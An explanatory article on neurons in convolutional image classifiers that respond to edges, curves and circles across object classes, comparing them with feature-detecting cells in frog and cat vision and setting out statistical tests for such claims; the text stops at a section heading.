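# Neurons in convolutional vision networks that detect edges, curves and circles regardless of class label

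## Convolutional networks and the feature detectors of the visual cortex

A convolutional neural network is a program that makes a prediction about an image, most often the name of the object in it, by passing the image through layers of small learned filters. Researchers have found filters that respond to edges, curves and circles in networks trained only to name objects, and these filters respond to such features in pictures of many different kinds of object. Neuroscientists had already found cells that respond to comparable features in animals, beginning with the frog's eye and the cat's brain in the 1950s. Some of the similarity exists because engineers based the general plan of these networks on the cat's visual cortex, the part of the brain's surface that handles signals from the eyes, and the rest arose in training.

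### How a convolutional network computes

A filter is a small grid of numbers called weights. To perform a convolution, the network lays the grid over one patch of the image, multiplies each weight by the brightness of the pixel beneath it, and adds up the products. It then shifts the grid by one or more pixels and repeats the calculation until it has covered the whole image.

A 3 × 3 filter can crudely detect vertical edges with the bright side on the right if its weights are −1 in the left column, 0 in the middle column and +1 in the right column. If brightness runs from 0 for black to 1 for white, the weighted sum is 3 over a patch that is white in the right column and black elsewhere, and −3 over its mirror image. The sum is 0 over an evenly grey patch, because the positive and negative weights cancel. It is also 0 over a horizontal border, where the left and right columns of the patch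 hold the same values.

The network then adds a learned constant, called the bias, and applies a rectified linear unit (ReLU), which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged: ReLU(z) = max(0, z). With a bias of zero, the mirror-image edge now gives 0 instead of −3. A negative bias sets a threshold, so that weak or partial matches also give 0. The ReLU also makes it useful to stack layers. A weighted sum of weighted sums is itself a weighted sum, so without a nonlinear step such as the ReLU, a stack of convolutions could do no more than a single convolution.

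The results for all positions form a feature map. A layer holds many filters and so produces many maps, and each filter with its map is one channel of the layer. Researchers who study vision networks usually call a channel a neuron, and the number that it outputs for a given patch its activation. A colour photograph enters with three channels (red, green and blue), while a deeper layer receives every map of the layer below, so its filters have depth as well as width and height. The activation of a neuron at position (x, y) is

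a(x, y) = max(0, b + Σ w(i, j, c) · h(x + i, y + j, c)),

where h is the layer below, c numbers its channels, w and b are the neuron's weights and bias, and the sum runs over all places (i, j) in the filter and all channels c. Above a layer of 64 channels, a 3 × 3 filter has 576 weights. Such a neuron can weigh a vertical edge at one spot together with a horizontal edge at the next, and so respond to a corner.

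A neuron's receptive field is the part of the image that can affect its activation. In the first layer it is as large as the filter. If the first two layers both have 3 × 3 filters, the second layer's receptive fields are 5 × 5 pixels, because each of its inputs already depends on a 3 × 3 patch. Most networks speed up this growth by pooling. Max-pooling keeps only the largest activation in each small block of a map. With 2 × 2 blocks, this halves the map's width and height and removes the information about where in the block the match was. One such step between the two layers increases the second layer's receptive fields to 8 × 8 pixels. In general, a layer with filters k wide adds (k − 1) × s pixels to the receptive field's width, where s is the distance in image pixels between neighbouring positions of the map below.

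The features that neurons respond to change with the size of their receptive fields. In *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks*, Barrett, Morcos and Macke (2018) report that neurons typically prefer edge-like features in the early layers, complex textures in later layers, and single object categories at the end. They add that the preferences of neurons in intermediate layers cannot always be meaningfully described in words.

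### Training on class labels

The weights start as random numbers, and a training program adjusts them automatically. The last layer has one output for each class label, or object category, and the network converts these outputs into probabilities that sum to one. For a training photograph labeled "zebra", the usual measure of error, the loss, is −log p, where p is the probability that the network assigned to "zebra". The loss is about 2.3 when p is 0.1 and about 0.1 when p is 0.9. An algorithm called backpropagation calculates how a tiny change to each weight in every layer would affect the loss, and the training program then moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. It repeats this many times over the whole collection of photographs.

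The label "zebra" applies to the whole photograph and doesn't indicate where the stripes are, or even that stripes exist. Many first-layer filters still become edge detectors, through a long series of small changes that each make the network slightly more accurate at naming objects.

Most of the work on individual neurons used two networks and one collection of photographs, ImageNet, which dates from 2009. The version for ImageNet's yearly recognition challenge contains over a million real-world images in a thousand object categories (Lindsay, 2020, *Convolutional Neural Networks as a Model of the Visual System*).

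AlexNet, named after its first author, Alex Krizhevsky, beat all earlier methods on that challenge by a wide margin in 2012 and made convolutional networks the standard tool of computer vision. It has eight layers, five of them convolutional, and 60 million parameters (weights and biases). Google's InceptionV1, also known as GoogLeNet, won the challenge in 2014 with 22 layers and roughly a tenth of AlexNet's parameters. It has a few ordinary convolutional layers followed by nine modules, which each apply filters of several sizes in parallel and stack the resulting maps. The modules have names such as "mixed3b", where the number and letter give the position in the network. Both networks are long out of date as image classifiers, but they still appeal to researchers partly because they are small enough for a person to look through all the neurons of a layer.

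AlexNet's first layer has 96 filters of 11 × 11 pixels, while the network distinguishes a thousand classes in images more than 200 pixels wide. There are too few filters for each class to have its own, and a patch that small seldom contains anything unique to one kind of object, so classes almost inevitably share some filters. Later layers are wider and have larger receptive fields, so their neurons can specialise in particular objects, and it is less obvious that they should respond to a curve or circle regardless of the object it belongs to.

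### Feature detectors in the frog

A nerve cell (called a "cell" here, since "neuron" refers to a unit in a network) fires brief electrical impulses, which an experimenter can count with a fine electrode beside it. Ganglion cells are the output cells of the retina, and their fibres make up the optic nerve. In 1938 the physiologist Keffer Hartline gave the name "receptive field" to the region of the retina where a change of light makes a given ganglion cell fire. In the frog, he found some ganglion cells that fire when a spot of light comes on, some that fire when it goes off, and some that fire briefly at both changes.

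Horace Barlow followed this up in *Summation and inhibition in the frog's retina* (1953). The "on-off" cells responded to a difference in light between the centre of the receptive field and its surroundings, and were very sensitive to movement. Their receptive fields were also about as large as a fly at the distance from which a frog can strike. Barlow found it hard to avoid the conclusion that these cells act as fly detectors. The encyclopedia article *Feature detection (nervous system)* quotes this remark as an early case of linking a receptive field to animal behaviour.

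In *What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain*, Lettvin, Maturana and colleagues (1959) suspected that the standard stimulus of the time, a small spot of light, could give true but misleading results, since a real object also has a size and an outline. They used magnets to move dark discs, squares and other objects across a grey metal hemisphere in front of a frog while recording from single fibres of its optic nerve. The fibres fell into four main groups, which responded to sharp contrast, to small convex objects, to moving edges, and to dimming.

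The convexity fibres are the most striking. One with a receptive field about 7° across did not respond when a dark square 8° wide moved through edge first, but responded well when the square moved corner first. The experimenters then waved a colour photograph of grass and flowers in front of the frog, and the fibre did not respond. It responded strongly when they moved a fly-sized object across the still photograph, but not when they fixed the object to the photograph and moved both together. A 300-fold change in illumination made little difference. In a passage that also circulates under the title *A system for detecting an accessible bug*, they admitted they were tempted to call these fibres "bug perceivers". However, the recordings show only that the fibres respond to a small, dark, convex object moving against its background, and a frog will also leap at a dangled bit of meat that fits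 this description.

In a later paper, *Pattern Recognition and the Responses of Sensory Neurons*, Barlow (1969) used the term "trigger feature" for the pattern that a cell responds to. His example was a cell in the rabbit's retina that fires when a spot moves one way and hardly at all when it moves back. The cell kept this preference at every background brightness he showed, even when the spot was darker than its background instead of brighter. This is called invariance, meaning that the response stays the same while some property of the image changes. Barlow thought that responding to a pattern was easier than not responding to the many other stimuli that share part of it.

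### Simple and complex cells in the cat

Following earlier electrode recordings from the eye, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel recorded from cells in the brain. In the cat, as in humans, signals from the retina pass through a relay, the lateral geniculate body, to the primary visual cortex, or V1. The cat's ganglion cells and relay cells have round receptive fields, with a centre and a surround that have opposite effects on firing. For *Receptive Fields of Single Neurones in the Cat's Striate Cortex* (Hubel and Wiesel, 1959), they shone a 1° spot of light on one place after another in the eye of an anaesthetised cat and marked on paper where it raised or lowered a cortical cell's firing. They studied 45 cells thoroughly, for two to nine hours each. Instead of round fields, the maps showed long parallel strips, with excitatory strips next to inhibitory ones.

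The shape of these maps explains which stimuli the cells responded to most strongly. One cell fired vigorously when an upright slit of light, 1° by 8°, lay along its excitatory strip. A horizontal slit through the same point had no effect, because it covered only a little of the excitatory strip and more of the inhibitory flanks. As the experimenters turned the slit towards the vertical, the cell began to respond, and its response rose quickly to a maximum.

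A tuning curve plots such responses against the angle of the slit. To measure one, the experimenter holds the other properties of the stimulus fixed, presents it at a series of angles, and counts impulses at each. The curve typically peaks at the preferred orientation and falls gradually on both sides, as in the example in LibreTexts' *Oriented Edge Detectors in Primary Visual Cortex*. The same procedure works for any property that an experimenter can vary gradually, and it works on a network neuron, with activation in place of impulses.

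Hubel and Wiesel (1962), in *Receptive Fields, Binocular Interaction and Functional Architecture in the Cat's Visual Cortex*, sorted 303 cortical cells into two types and classed 233 as simple. A simple cell has separate excitatory and inhibitory regions. The effects of light add up within a region and cancel between opposing regions, and a map made with small spots of light can predict, at least roughly, how the cell will respond to other shapes. In the simplest arrangement, one excitatory region lies beside one inhibitory region, as in the −1, 0, +1 filter. Tilting the stimulus by more than 5 to 10° or shifting it slightly usually reduced the response greatly.

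The other 70 cells were complex. They were as selective for orientation as the simple cells but much less selective for position. One responded to a vertical edge anywhere within a region about 16° long, which no map of excitatory and inhibitory spots could explain. Hubel and Wiesel noted that their count of 233 simple cells may be too high, because they had tested 117 of them mainly with moving stimuli and further study might have shown some of those to be complex.

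Hubel and Wiesel proposed a wiring scheme to explain both types. In their scheme, a simple cell receives input from a row of relay cells with round fields, so its own field is elongated and it responds to a bar. A complex cell receives input from many simple cells with the same preferred orientation but slightly different positions, so it responds to the bar in any of those positions. Barlow compared these operations to logic. The simple cell performs something like an "and", since it responds strongly only when all parts of the bar are present, and the complex cell performs something like an "or", since a bar in any of the positions is enough. Hubel and Wiesel called the scheme tentative and warned against taking it literally. They had inferred it from the receptive fields and from the way cells of like orientation lie together in columns, without tracing the connections.

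By the 1970s the "feature detector" was an established concept. *The Feature Detector* (Mollon, 1977) applied the term to cells that seem designed to detect features that either have immediate biological significance for the animal or are especially informative for identifying objects. A bug-sized dark spot has immediate significance for a frog, whereas an oriented edge is useful to a cat because of what later stages of visual processing can build from it.

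Those later stages lie along the ventral stream, which runs from V1, at the back of the brain, through V2 and V4 to inferotemporal cortex (IT), in the lower part of the temporal lobe at the side of the head. Barrett and colleagues note that along this route, receptive fields grow larger, preferences grow more complex, and responses become less sensitive to changes in the image. Researchers have found cells in V4 that are tuned to the shape of an object's boundary, and cells in IT that respond to whole objects.

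### From Hubel and Wiesel's scheme to network design

In 1980 the Japanese engineer Kunihiko Fukushima turned the scheme into a working model, the Neocognitron. Its S-cells (for "simple") are grouped into "planes", and all the cells in a plane apply the same small grid of weights, each at a different location in the image. Its C-cells (for "complex") each combine the outputs of several S-cells from one plane at neighbouring locations. The output of this pair of layers feeds a second pair, and so on. Fukushima repeated the arrangement, which Hubel and Wiesel had described in a single stretch of cortex, to imitate the whole ventral stream.

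A modern convolutional network keeps this plan almost unchanged, but the learning method is different. Fukushima's plane of S-cells is now called a feature map. His C-cells became pooling units, and HMAX, a prominent model of the 1990s, already computed their responses by taking the maximum of their inputs. The Neocognitron learned its weights from repeated exposure to unlabelled images. In 1989 a small convolutional network learned to classify handwritten digits from labelled examples by backpropagation, and AlexNet applied the same method to ImageNet in 2012.

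This history limits what a resemblance to the brain can prove. Lindsay points out that networks are designed to have stacked stages, maps that preserve the layout of the image, and receptive fields that grow with depth, so these features are no evidence that a network computes as the cortex does. Only similarities that nobody engineered can count as evidence. Much of a neuron's indifference to position is also engineered, because a network applies the same filter everywhere, and a neuron that detects an edge in one corner of the image must detect it in the others too. The cortex has no such copying mechanism. Hubel and Wiesel found that each small region of the visual field is represented repeatedly, in successive columns of cells that prefer different orientations. A single network neuron therefore corresponds to a whole sheet of cells with the same preference, a difference that comparisons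 between "a neuron" and "a cell" leave out.

AlexNet's architecture sets the width of its first filters at 11 pixels, but it doesn't make them respond more strongly to edges than to random speckle. If edge filters appear in the first layer, and curve and circle detectors in later layers, they come from weights learned in training.

The preference for edges that cats and networks share may owe more to the images they see than to the task of naming objects. Edges are among the most conspicuous regularities in natural images, and LibreTexts describes a simulation of V1 that developed oriented edge detectors from small windows of scenes such as mountains and trees, using a self-organising rule that involves no object names.

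## What it means for a neuron to detect a feature regardless of class

The statement "this neuron detects curves" can mean several things, and evidence for one may not establish the others. It can mean that a curve is present whenever the neuron responds strongly, or that the neuron responds strongly whenever a curve is present. It can also mean that the curve causes the response, that changes in colour or texture don't affect it, or that no unrelated shape has the same effect. "Regardless of class" is also ambiguous, and even a perfect curve detector would not satisfy its most literal reading.

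### Hits, false alarms and base rates

A neuron's activation is a number, so to compare it with whether a patch contains a curve, researchers usually pick a threshold and say that the neuron "fires" when its activation is above it. Someone also has to decide what counts as a curve. The hit rate is how often the neuron fires on patches that contain a curve, and the false-alarm rate is how often it fires on patches that don't. Precision is the share of the neuron's firings that are on patches with a curve.

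A high hit rate and a low false-alarm rate don't guarantee high precision, because precision also depends on the base rate, meaning how common curves are. Suppose that 1% of patches contain a curve, and that a neuron fires on 80% of those and on 1% of the rest. Out of 10,000 patches, 100 contain a curve, and the neuron fires on 80 of them. It also fires on 99 of the 9,900 patches without one. Of its 179 firings, only 80, or about 45%, are to curves. In general, with base rate p, hit rate h and false-alarm rate f,

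precision = hp / (hp + f(1 − p)).

If curves were ten times rarer, the same neuron's precision would be about 7%. For precision to reach 90% at the original base rate and the same hit rate, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.09%. Raising the threshold would lower the false-alarm rate, but it would usually lower the hit rate too.

Whether to call such a neuron a "detector" is partly a matter of terminology. Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020) suggest in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs* that the word might be reasonable if some threshold gives more hits than misses and more hits than false alarms. At the threshold above, the example neuron has 80 hits, 20 misses and 99 false alarms, so it meets the first condition but not the second.

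The main example is a neuron in the sixth layer of AlexNet, where each neuron receives input from the whole image. Its activations were recorded for the 721,536 ImageNet photographs that the network classified correctly, including 1,241 of Monarch butterflies. The neuron doesn't activate at all for 72 of the Monarch photographs. It still looks like a Monarch detector to anyone who checks only the 60 photographs with the highest activations, because 59 of them show Monarchs, but those 59 are only 5% of the Monarch photographs.

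A lower threshold catches more Monarchs, but also many more photographs of other things. The gap between the hit rate and the false-alarm rate is widest, at 0.82, at a threshold where roughly 99% of the photographs above it show something other than a Monarch. Much of that 99% reflects how rare Monarchs are, since they make up only 0.17% of the photographs. A gap of 0.82 means that the false-alarm rate is at most 18%, but 18% of the other photographs would be about 130,000, a hundred times the number of Monarchs. The neuron is selective, though far from a reliable test for the butterfly, and Gale and colleagues conclude that it responds to some unknown feature that is more frequent in Monarchs than in other classes.

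Base rates also affect the scores that researchers use to decide whether a description fits a neuron. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, illustrate the problem with six pictures: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. A neuron fires on the dogs and the cat, so the right description is "pet". Someone who looks only at the pictures on which it fires will find that "animal" fits them just as well, because all three do show animals. The mistake only becomes visible in the bear, the monkey and the flamingo, which are animals on which the neuron does not fire. (They call the share of firings that fit the description "recall", and the hit rate "precision". This reverses the usage of Gale and colleagues, because they treat the description as a prediction of the neuron's activity instead of treating the neuron as a test for the feature.)

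They then put 18 scores through two checks. In one check, they started from the correct labels for a neuron and deleted half of them at random, which makes the description too narrow. In the other, they doubled the number of labels by adding wrong ones at random, which makes it too broad. A usable score should fall in both cases. Only five scores reliably did:

- the correlation between activations and labels;
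- cosine similarity, a close relative of correlation;
- the F1-score, which is the harmonic mean of precision and hit rate;
- intersection over union, which is the number of inputs where the neuron fires and the feature is present, divided by the number where at least one of these is true;
- the area under the curve that plots precision against hit rate as the threshold changes.

Rare features caused most of the failures. Plain accuracy counts both hits and correct silences, so the example neuron above is correct on 98.8% of the patches, while a neuron that never fired would be correct on 99%. The example neuron's F1-score is only 0.57, and its intersection over union is 0.40. Judging a neuron by its strongest images alone failed for a different reason: adding false labels never lowered the score. The strongest images can show that a description is too narrow, but not that it is too broad.

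### Causality, generality, purity and family

"Curve Detectors", a 2020 paper on InceptionV1, treats it as fairly easy to show that strong responses from the network's curve neurons coincide with curves. It distinguishes this from four more contentious claims, which it calls causality, generality, purity and family, and each of these needs its own kind of evidence.

Causality means that the neuron responds to the curve itself and not to something that tends to accompany curves, such as the numerals inside a clock's rim. Sorting natural photographs cannot establish this on its own, because the two occur together. The experimenter has to change one and keep the other, for example by straightening the rim or by drawing a curve on a blank background. Another method, feature visualisation, starts from noise and adjusts the pixels to raise the neuron's activation. If curves appear without the things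 that usually accompany them, this shows that a curve is enough to produce a strong response, but someone still has to find out which parts of ordinary photographs contribute to the neuron's responses to them.

A curve neuron is general if it responds to a wide variety of curves, whatever their colour, brightness or texture and over a range of radii. This is a claim of invariance, like Barlow's about the cell in the rabbit's retina. The natural test is to show the neuron artificial curves that differ in one property at a time. A neuron that responded only to white curves on black would lack generality, even if it had perfect precision and a clear causal link to curves. Invariance always covers a limited set of properties, which for curve neurons excludes orientation. A neuron that prefers curves bulging upwards can be fully general in this sense while barely responding to curves bulging downwards.

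Purity means that the neuron has no meaningful second function. The images that activate it most strongly are especially weak evidence of this, because a second function might show up only at moderate activations. The experimenter has to sample patches from the whole range of activations and look at what is in them. Even then, a sample can only limit how common exceptions are. If 300 randomly chosen firings are all responses to curves, one can be 95% confident that other causes account for less than about 1% of firings. Deciding what counts as a second function also takes some judgement. Curve neurons respond weakly to straight edges, which can be regarded as very flat curves, whereas a neuron that responded to curves and to dog faces would be polysemantic.

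Calling a set of curve-detecting neurons a family is a claim that together they cover every orientation of the curve. The evidence is each neuron's tuning curve, plotted on a shared axis to show any gaps between neighbouring peaks. A gap would be evidence that the set doesn't cover every orientation, but not that any one neuron in it fails to detect curves.

All four concern what makes the neurons respond. Measuring how much the network relies on them requires other experiments, such as switching a neuron off and recording the loss of accuracy. Barrett and colleagues report that a neuron's selectivity for a class predicts little about the size of that loss.

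### Three readings of "regardless of class"

Let r be the activation on a patch, let F be 1 if the feature is present and 0 if it is absent, and let C be the class of the photograph that the patch comes from. The claim that a neuron detects curves regardless of class could then mean any of these:

- Selectivity within every class: in clocks, in zebras and in every other class, mean r is higher with the feature than without it. In symbols, E[r | F = 1, C = c] > E[r | F = 0, C = c] for every class c, where E stands for the mean.
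- Equal response: mean r to the feature is the same in every class, so E[r | F = 1, C = c] does not depend on c.
- No class information: r has the same distribution in every class, P(r | C = c) = P(r), so that the activation gives no clue to the class.

Even a perfect detector's activation carries information about class when the feature is more common in some classes than in others, so "regardless of class" can't mean "with no class information". Suppose that half of all clock patches and 5% of zebra patches contain a curve, and that a sample has equally many patches from each class. A perfect detector outputs 1 for a curve and 0 for anything else, so its mean activation is 0.5 on clocks and 0.05 on zebras. Guessing "clock" whenever it outputs 1 would be right ten times out of eleven. On average, the activation provides about 0.2 bits of information about the class, out of the 1 bit needed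 to separate two equally likely classes.

The argument doesn't depend on these numbers. Let a neuron have mean activation m₁ to the feature and m₀ without it, the same in every class, and let q(c) be the share of patches in class c that contain the feature. Its mean activation in class c is then

E[r | C = c] = m₀ + q(c) · (m₁ − m₀).

Any two classes with different q(c) have different means unless m₁ equals m₀, in which case the neuron isn't selective for the feature. To satisfy "no class information", a selective neuron would have to respond differently to the same feature in different classes, which is close to the opposite of detecting it regardless of class. For instance, it might have to respond more weakly to curves in clocks to offset the number of curves they contain.

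For the same reason, one shouldn't expect precision to be equal across classes. The neuron with a hit rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 1% has a precision of 45% in a class where 1% of patches contain curves and 90% in a class where 10% do, even though it responds to curves in the same way in both.

Two readings of "regardless of class" are worth testing. One is that the neuron is selective for the feature within every class, and the other is that it responds equally to the feature across classes. Neither implies the other. A neuron whose mean activation is 10 for curves in clocks, 3 for curves in zebras and 1 for everything else is selective for curves within both classes but responds to them unequally. A broken neuron that always outputs 3 responds equally across classes but isn't selective.

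Selectivity has to be tested within each class, because pooling the classes can produce a false result. A neuron might output 10 for every patch of a clock and 0 for every patch of a zebra, whether or not the patch contains a curve. With the same frequencies of curves as before, its mean activation over both classes is 9.1 on patches with a curve and 3.4 on patches without one. It looks like a curve neuron only because most of the curves are in clocks.

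A neuron's responses to a feature need not be exactly equal across classes. The rim of a clock tends to be a cleaner arc, with higher contrast, than the curve of a zebra's back against dry grass. A neuron may therefore respond more strongly to the rim because it is a better curve, not because it belongs to a clock. A fair comparison uses curves that match in contrast, size and curvature. Even then, with a thousand classes and enough photographs, some differences will always be statistically significant, so it is more useful to measure how large they are compared with the effect of the curve.

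### A feature-by-class table

An experiment can test both readings by crossing the feature with the class. The rows of the table are "curve" and "no curve", the columns are classes, and each cell contains the neuron's activations on the same number of images. Ideally, the experimenter draws the same curves into pictures of every class, or renders the pictures by computer, so that the curves match. One can then write each activation as a sum:

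activation = overall mean + feature effect + class effect + interaction + remainder.

The feature effect is how far the average for patches with (or without) a curve lies from the overall mean. The class effect is defined the same way, using the average for each class. The interaction is what remains of a cell's mean after subtracting the overall mean and both effects, and it measures how much the effect of a curve depends on the image's class. The remainder is the variation between images in the same cell. If all cells hold equally many images, the variances of these parts add up to the total variance, so each part has a definite share. In natural photographs, most of the curves may be in a few classes. Feature and class are then correlated, and there is no unique way to divide the variance between them.

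Here are the cell means for four invented neurons, with the shares of the variance among the four means:

| Invented neuron | Clock, curve | Clock, no curve | Zebra, curve | Zebra, no curve | Feature | Class | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responds to curves | 10 | 2 | 10 | 2 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Responds to clocks | 10 | 10 | 2 | 2 | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Responds to curves in clocks only | 10 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 33% | 33% | 33% |
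| Responds to curves, slightly more in clocks | 10 | 2 | 8 | 2 | 96% | 2% | 2% |

For the neuron in the bottom row, the overall mean is 5.5. Activation averages 9 when curves are present and 2 when they are absent, a feature effect of ±3.5. The class averages are 6 and 5, a class effect of ±0.5, and an interaction of ±0.5 accounts for the remaining difference in each cell. Squaring these effects gives 12.25, 0.25 and 0.25, and dividing each by their sum, 12.75, gives the shares. This neuron is selective within both classes but narrowly misses equal response. Most people would probably say that it detects curves regardless of class, though a test that required exact equality would reject it.

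The cell means are still necessary alongside the shares because a large interaction can have different causes. The neuron might respond to curves in every class but by very different amounts, which is compatible with selectivity within every class. Or its activation might go up with curves in clocks and down with curves in zebras, in which case it isn't selective for curves within every class.

When there are many classes, class can also appear to explain some of the variance by chance. If someone assigned photographs to 1,000 classes at random, ten to a class, class would still appear to account for about 10% of the variance, because averages of ten differ by luck. The experimenter can estimate this amount by shuffling the labels, and should compare it with the effect measured using the real labels.

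Aubry and Russell (2015) did an earlier analysis of this kind in *Understanding deep features with computer-generated imagery*. They showed trained networks computer-generated pictures, in which they could vary one property independently of the others. In their simplest experiment, they placed a small black rectangle at 36 positions on a white background in each of 12 aspect ratios, keeping its area constant. They then split the responses of AlexNet's later layers into a part due to position, a part due to aspect ratio and a residual. A network without random elements always gives the same response to the same picture, so with one picture per combination, the residual is due entirely to the interaction between position and aspect ratio.

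In the last pooling layer, position accounted for 49.8% of the variance, aspect ratio for 9.5% and the residual for 40.8%. Two layers later, in the last layer before the class outputs, the shares were 33.9%, 37.0% and 29.1%. The later layer thus depended more on the rectangle's shape and less on its position, and the effects of the two properties were easier to separate. Aubry and Russell calculated these shares across all the neurons in a layer, and they varied two visual properties rather than a feature and a class. The same calculation works for a single neuron, with the object's class as one of the factors.

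### A neuron whose strongest images are nearly all clocks

A curve detector can look like a clock detector when judged only by the images that activate it most strongly. Suppose that 3,000 of a million photographs show clocks, and that a neuron responds most strongly to a clean arc of a particular size, which appears in 30% of the clock photographs and 0.01% of the others. Then 900 clock photographs and about 100 others contain such an arc, so clocks make up 90% of the neuron's strongest images. Suppose also that passable curves, which activate the neuron moderately, appear in half of the clock photographs and 5% of the others. Then 1,500 clock photographs and about 50,000 others contain one, so clocks make up only 3% of the photographs with passable curves. Lowering the activation threshold to include these photographs would make the neuron look like a curve detector, even though what it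 responds to hasn't changed.

The images that most strongly activate one of InceptionV1's curve neurons include many clocks. In *Understanding Trained CNNs by Indexing Neuron Selectivity*, Rafegas, Vanrell and colleagues (2017) identify a "digital-clock" neuron in the second convolutional layer of VGG-M, using an index calculated from the class labels of the 100 images that activate a neuron most strongly. Neurons in that layer have receptive fields of 27 × 27 pixels, too small to cover more than a fragment of most clocks. The neuron might be responding to the short bright bars that make up the digits, which would produce the same list of labels.

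The feature-by-class table distinguishes a curve detector from a clock detector or a neuron that requires both, because it includes combinations missing from the images that activate the neuron most strongly. These are clocks without the arc, such as square clocks or round ones with the rim painted over, and arcs without the clock, such as plates, coins and wheels. A curve detector responds to the plate but not the square clock, and a clock detector does the opposite. A neuron that requires both responds to neither. If the neuron responds to the square clock, it may still be detecting a part that clocks share, such as the numerals or the hands. To find out, the experimenter has to repeat the test with that part as the feature, using, for example, numerals on a road sign and a clock face without numerals.

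Even if the neuron qualifies as a curve detector, its average activation is still higher on clocks than on most other classes, because clocks contain more of the curves it responds to. A neuron with a higher average response to one class is class-selective by the usual definition. A neuron can therefore be class-selective and still detect a feature regardless of class, meaning that it responds to a given curve the same way on a clock as on a plate.

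## Neurons selective for edges

First-layer neurons act directly on pixels, so one can work out by hand what an edge neuron responds to. The earlier 3 × 3 filter has columns of −1, 0 and +1 and a bias of zero. On a patch whose columns have brightness 0.2, 0.2 and 0.8, the right column contributes 3 × 0.8 = 2.4 and the left column −3 × 0.2 = −0.6, so the weighted sum is 1.8. The neuron outputs 0 if the same edge is horizontal, because the weighted sum is 0, and also if the contrast is reversed, because the ReLU sets the sum of −1.8 to 0.

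The filter responds to vertical edges that are brighter on the right, but it also responds to diagonal edges. Take a diagonal edge at full contrast, with rows (0, 0, 1), (0, 1, 1) and (1, 1, 1). Its right column adds up to 3 and its left column to 1, so the filter outputs 2, which is more than it outputs for the vertical edge above. A faint vertical edge, with columns of 0.45, 0.45 and 0.55, gives only 0.3. Any threshold low enough to detect the faint vertical edge would also accept the strong diagonal one.

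The sum depends on both how well the pattern matches the filter and the contrast of the patch. An activation of 0.3 could come from the faint vertical edge or from the diagonal edge at 15% of its contrast. Dividing the sum by the contrast would remove the effect of contrast. If contrast is the square root of the summed squared deviations from the patch's average brightness, both vertical edges come to 2.12 after the division and the diagonal edge to 1.41. A single linear filter can't do this, because a weighted sum can't divide by a quantity that changes from patch to patch.

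A single vertical-edge filter with a ReLU measures how much brighter the right of a patch is than the left. It can respond equally to a weak edge at its preferred orientation and a strong edge at a neighbouring one. It also can't distinguish edges from lines, since a thin bright line along the right column gives the patch the same pixel values as the border of a large bright area.

### AlexNet's first layer and the Gabor function

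The filters that networks learn are larger and smoother than this one. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2017; first published in 2012) describes AlexNet, whose 96 first-layer filters each hold 11 × 11 × 3 = 363 weights. When the weights are displayed as small colour pictures, many filters show parallel light and dark stripes, at various orientations and widths, that fade towards the border of the window. Most of the others show smooth blobs of colour or two contrasting colours side by side.

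The network was too large for one graphics processor of the time, so its makers divided it between two, with 48 first-layer filters on each. In every training run, the filters on one processor became nearly colourless and those on the other mostly coloured.

A standard formula for the striped filters is the Gabor function, a wave multiplied by a bell-shaped envelope:

G(x, y) = c · cos(2πf·x′ + φ) · exp(−(x′² + y′²) / 2σ²),

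where x′ = x cos θ + y sin θ is the distance from the centre measured across the stripes, and y′ = −x sin θ + y cos θ is the distance along them. The angle θ sets the orientation, f the number of stripes per unit of distance, σ the size of the envelope and c the contrast. The phase φ sets where the stripes fall within the envelope. At φ = 0 a light stripe runs down the middle with a dark one on either side, which suits a thin line. At φ = −90° the cosine becomes a sine, and a dark half meets a light half, which suits an edge. The −1, 0, +1 filter is a very coarse Gabor function of the second kind. The receptive fields of many simple cells in the visual cortex also fit Gabor functions well.

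Among image patches with the same energy (the sum of the squared pixel values), a linear filter responds most strongly to a copy of its own weights. A picture of a first-layer neuron's weights therefore also shows its preferred stimulus. A Gabor-like neuron responds more strongly to a few stripes of the right width than to a single clean border, so "edge neuron" is a slightly loose name for it.

### Why training on class labels produces edge filters

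Neighbouring pixels in a photograph usually have similar brightness, and overall brightness depends on the lighting more than on the object. A filter whose weights add up to zero ignores overall brightness and responds only to changes within the patch. Many sharp changes lie along the borders of objects and their parts, and a network can use them to recognise nearly every kind of shape. A small change that makes a first-layer filter more edge-like can therefore lower the loss on photographs of many classes. This is a plausible account of how backpropagation produces edge filters, but it doesn't establish how much the labels contribute and how much the photographs do.

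Evidence that labels are unnecessary came well before AlexNet. In 1996, Olshausen and Field, in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, took up the idea that the visual cortex encodes natural images efficiently. Their algorithm describes each image patch I as a weighted combination of learned patterns gᵢ, with coefficients aᵢ, and adjusts both to make this quantity small:

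Σ (I − Σ aᵢgᵢ)² + λ Σ S(aᵢ).

The first term is the reconstruction error, summed over pixels. The second applies a penalty S, such as the absolute value, to every nonzero coefficient, and λ sets its weight. The penalty makes the code sparse, so only a few patterns are active for any one patch. Encoding a border that crosses a patch takes one coefficient if the dictionary contains a matching edge, but dozens if it contains only single pixels.

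When trained on natural images, this algorithm produces patterns that are localised, oriented and restricted to a narrow range of stripe widths. Olshausen and Field characterised the receptive fields of simple cells by the same three properties. The algorithm doesn't use object labels.

Image statistics don't give this result under every learning rule. In a second paper of the same year, Olshausen and Field (1996) show the principal components of 8 × 8 patches from natural scenes. Principal component analysis finds the patterns that account for the most variance, with no preference for having few of them active. These patterns were not localised, and as a set they did not resemble the receptive fields of simple cells. So natural images are enough only when combined with something like the sparseness penalty. In a network trained on labels, the small window of each filter imposes some localisation,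 and the ReLU sets the output of many neurons to zero on any given patch, but neither is equivalent to the explicit penalty in the formula.

*Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set* (1997) extended the work to codes with more patterns than the patch has dimensions. A recent encoder that needs no class labels is the variational autoencoder, a network trained to reproduce its input from a compressed description. In *TAVAE* (2026), 1,415 of the 1,799 units in such a description (79%) were orientation-selective, meaning that a bell-shaped tuning curve fit their responses to striped patterns much better than a flat line did.

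### How an edge neuron could still depend on class

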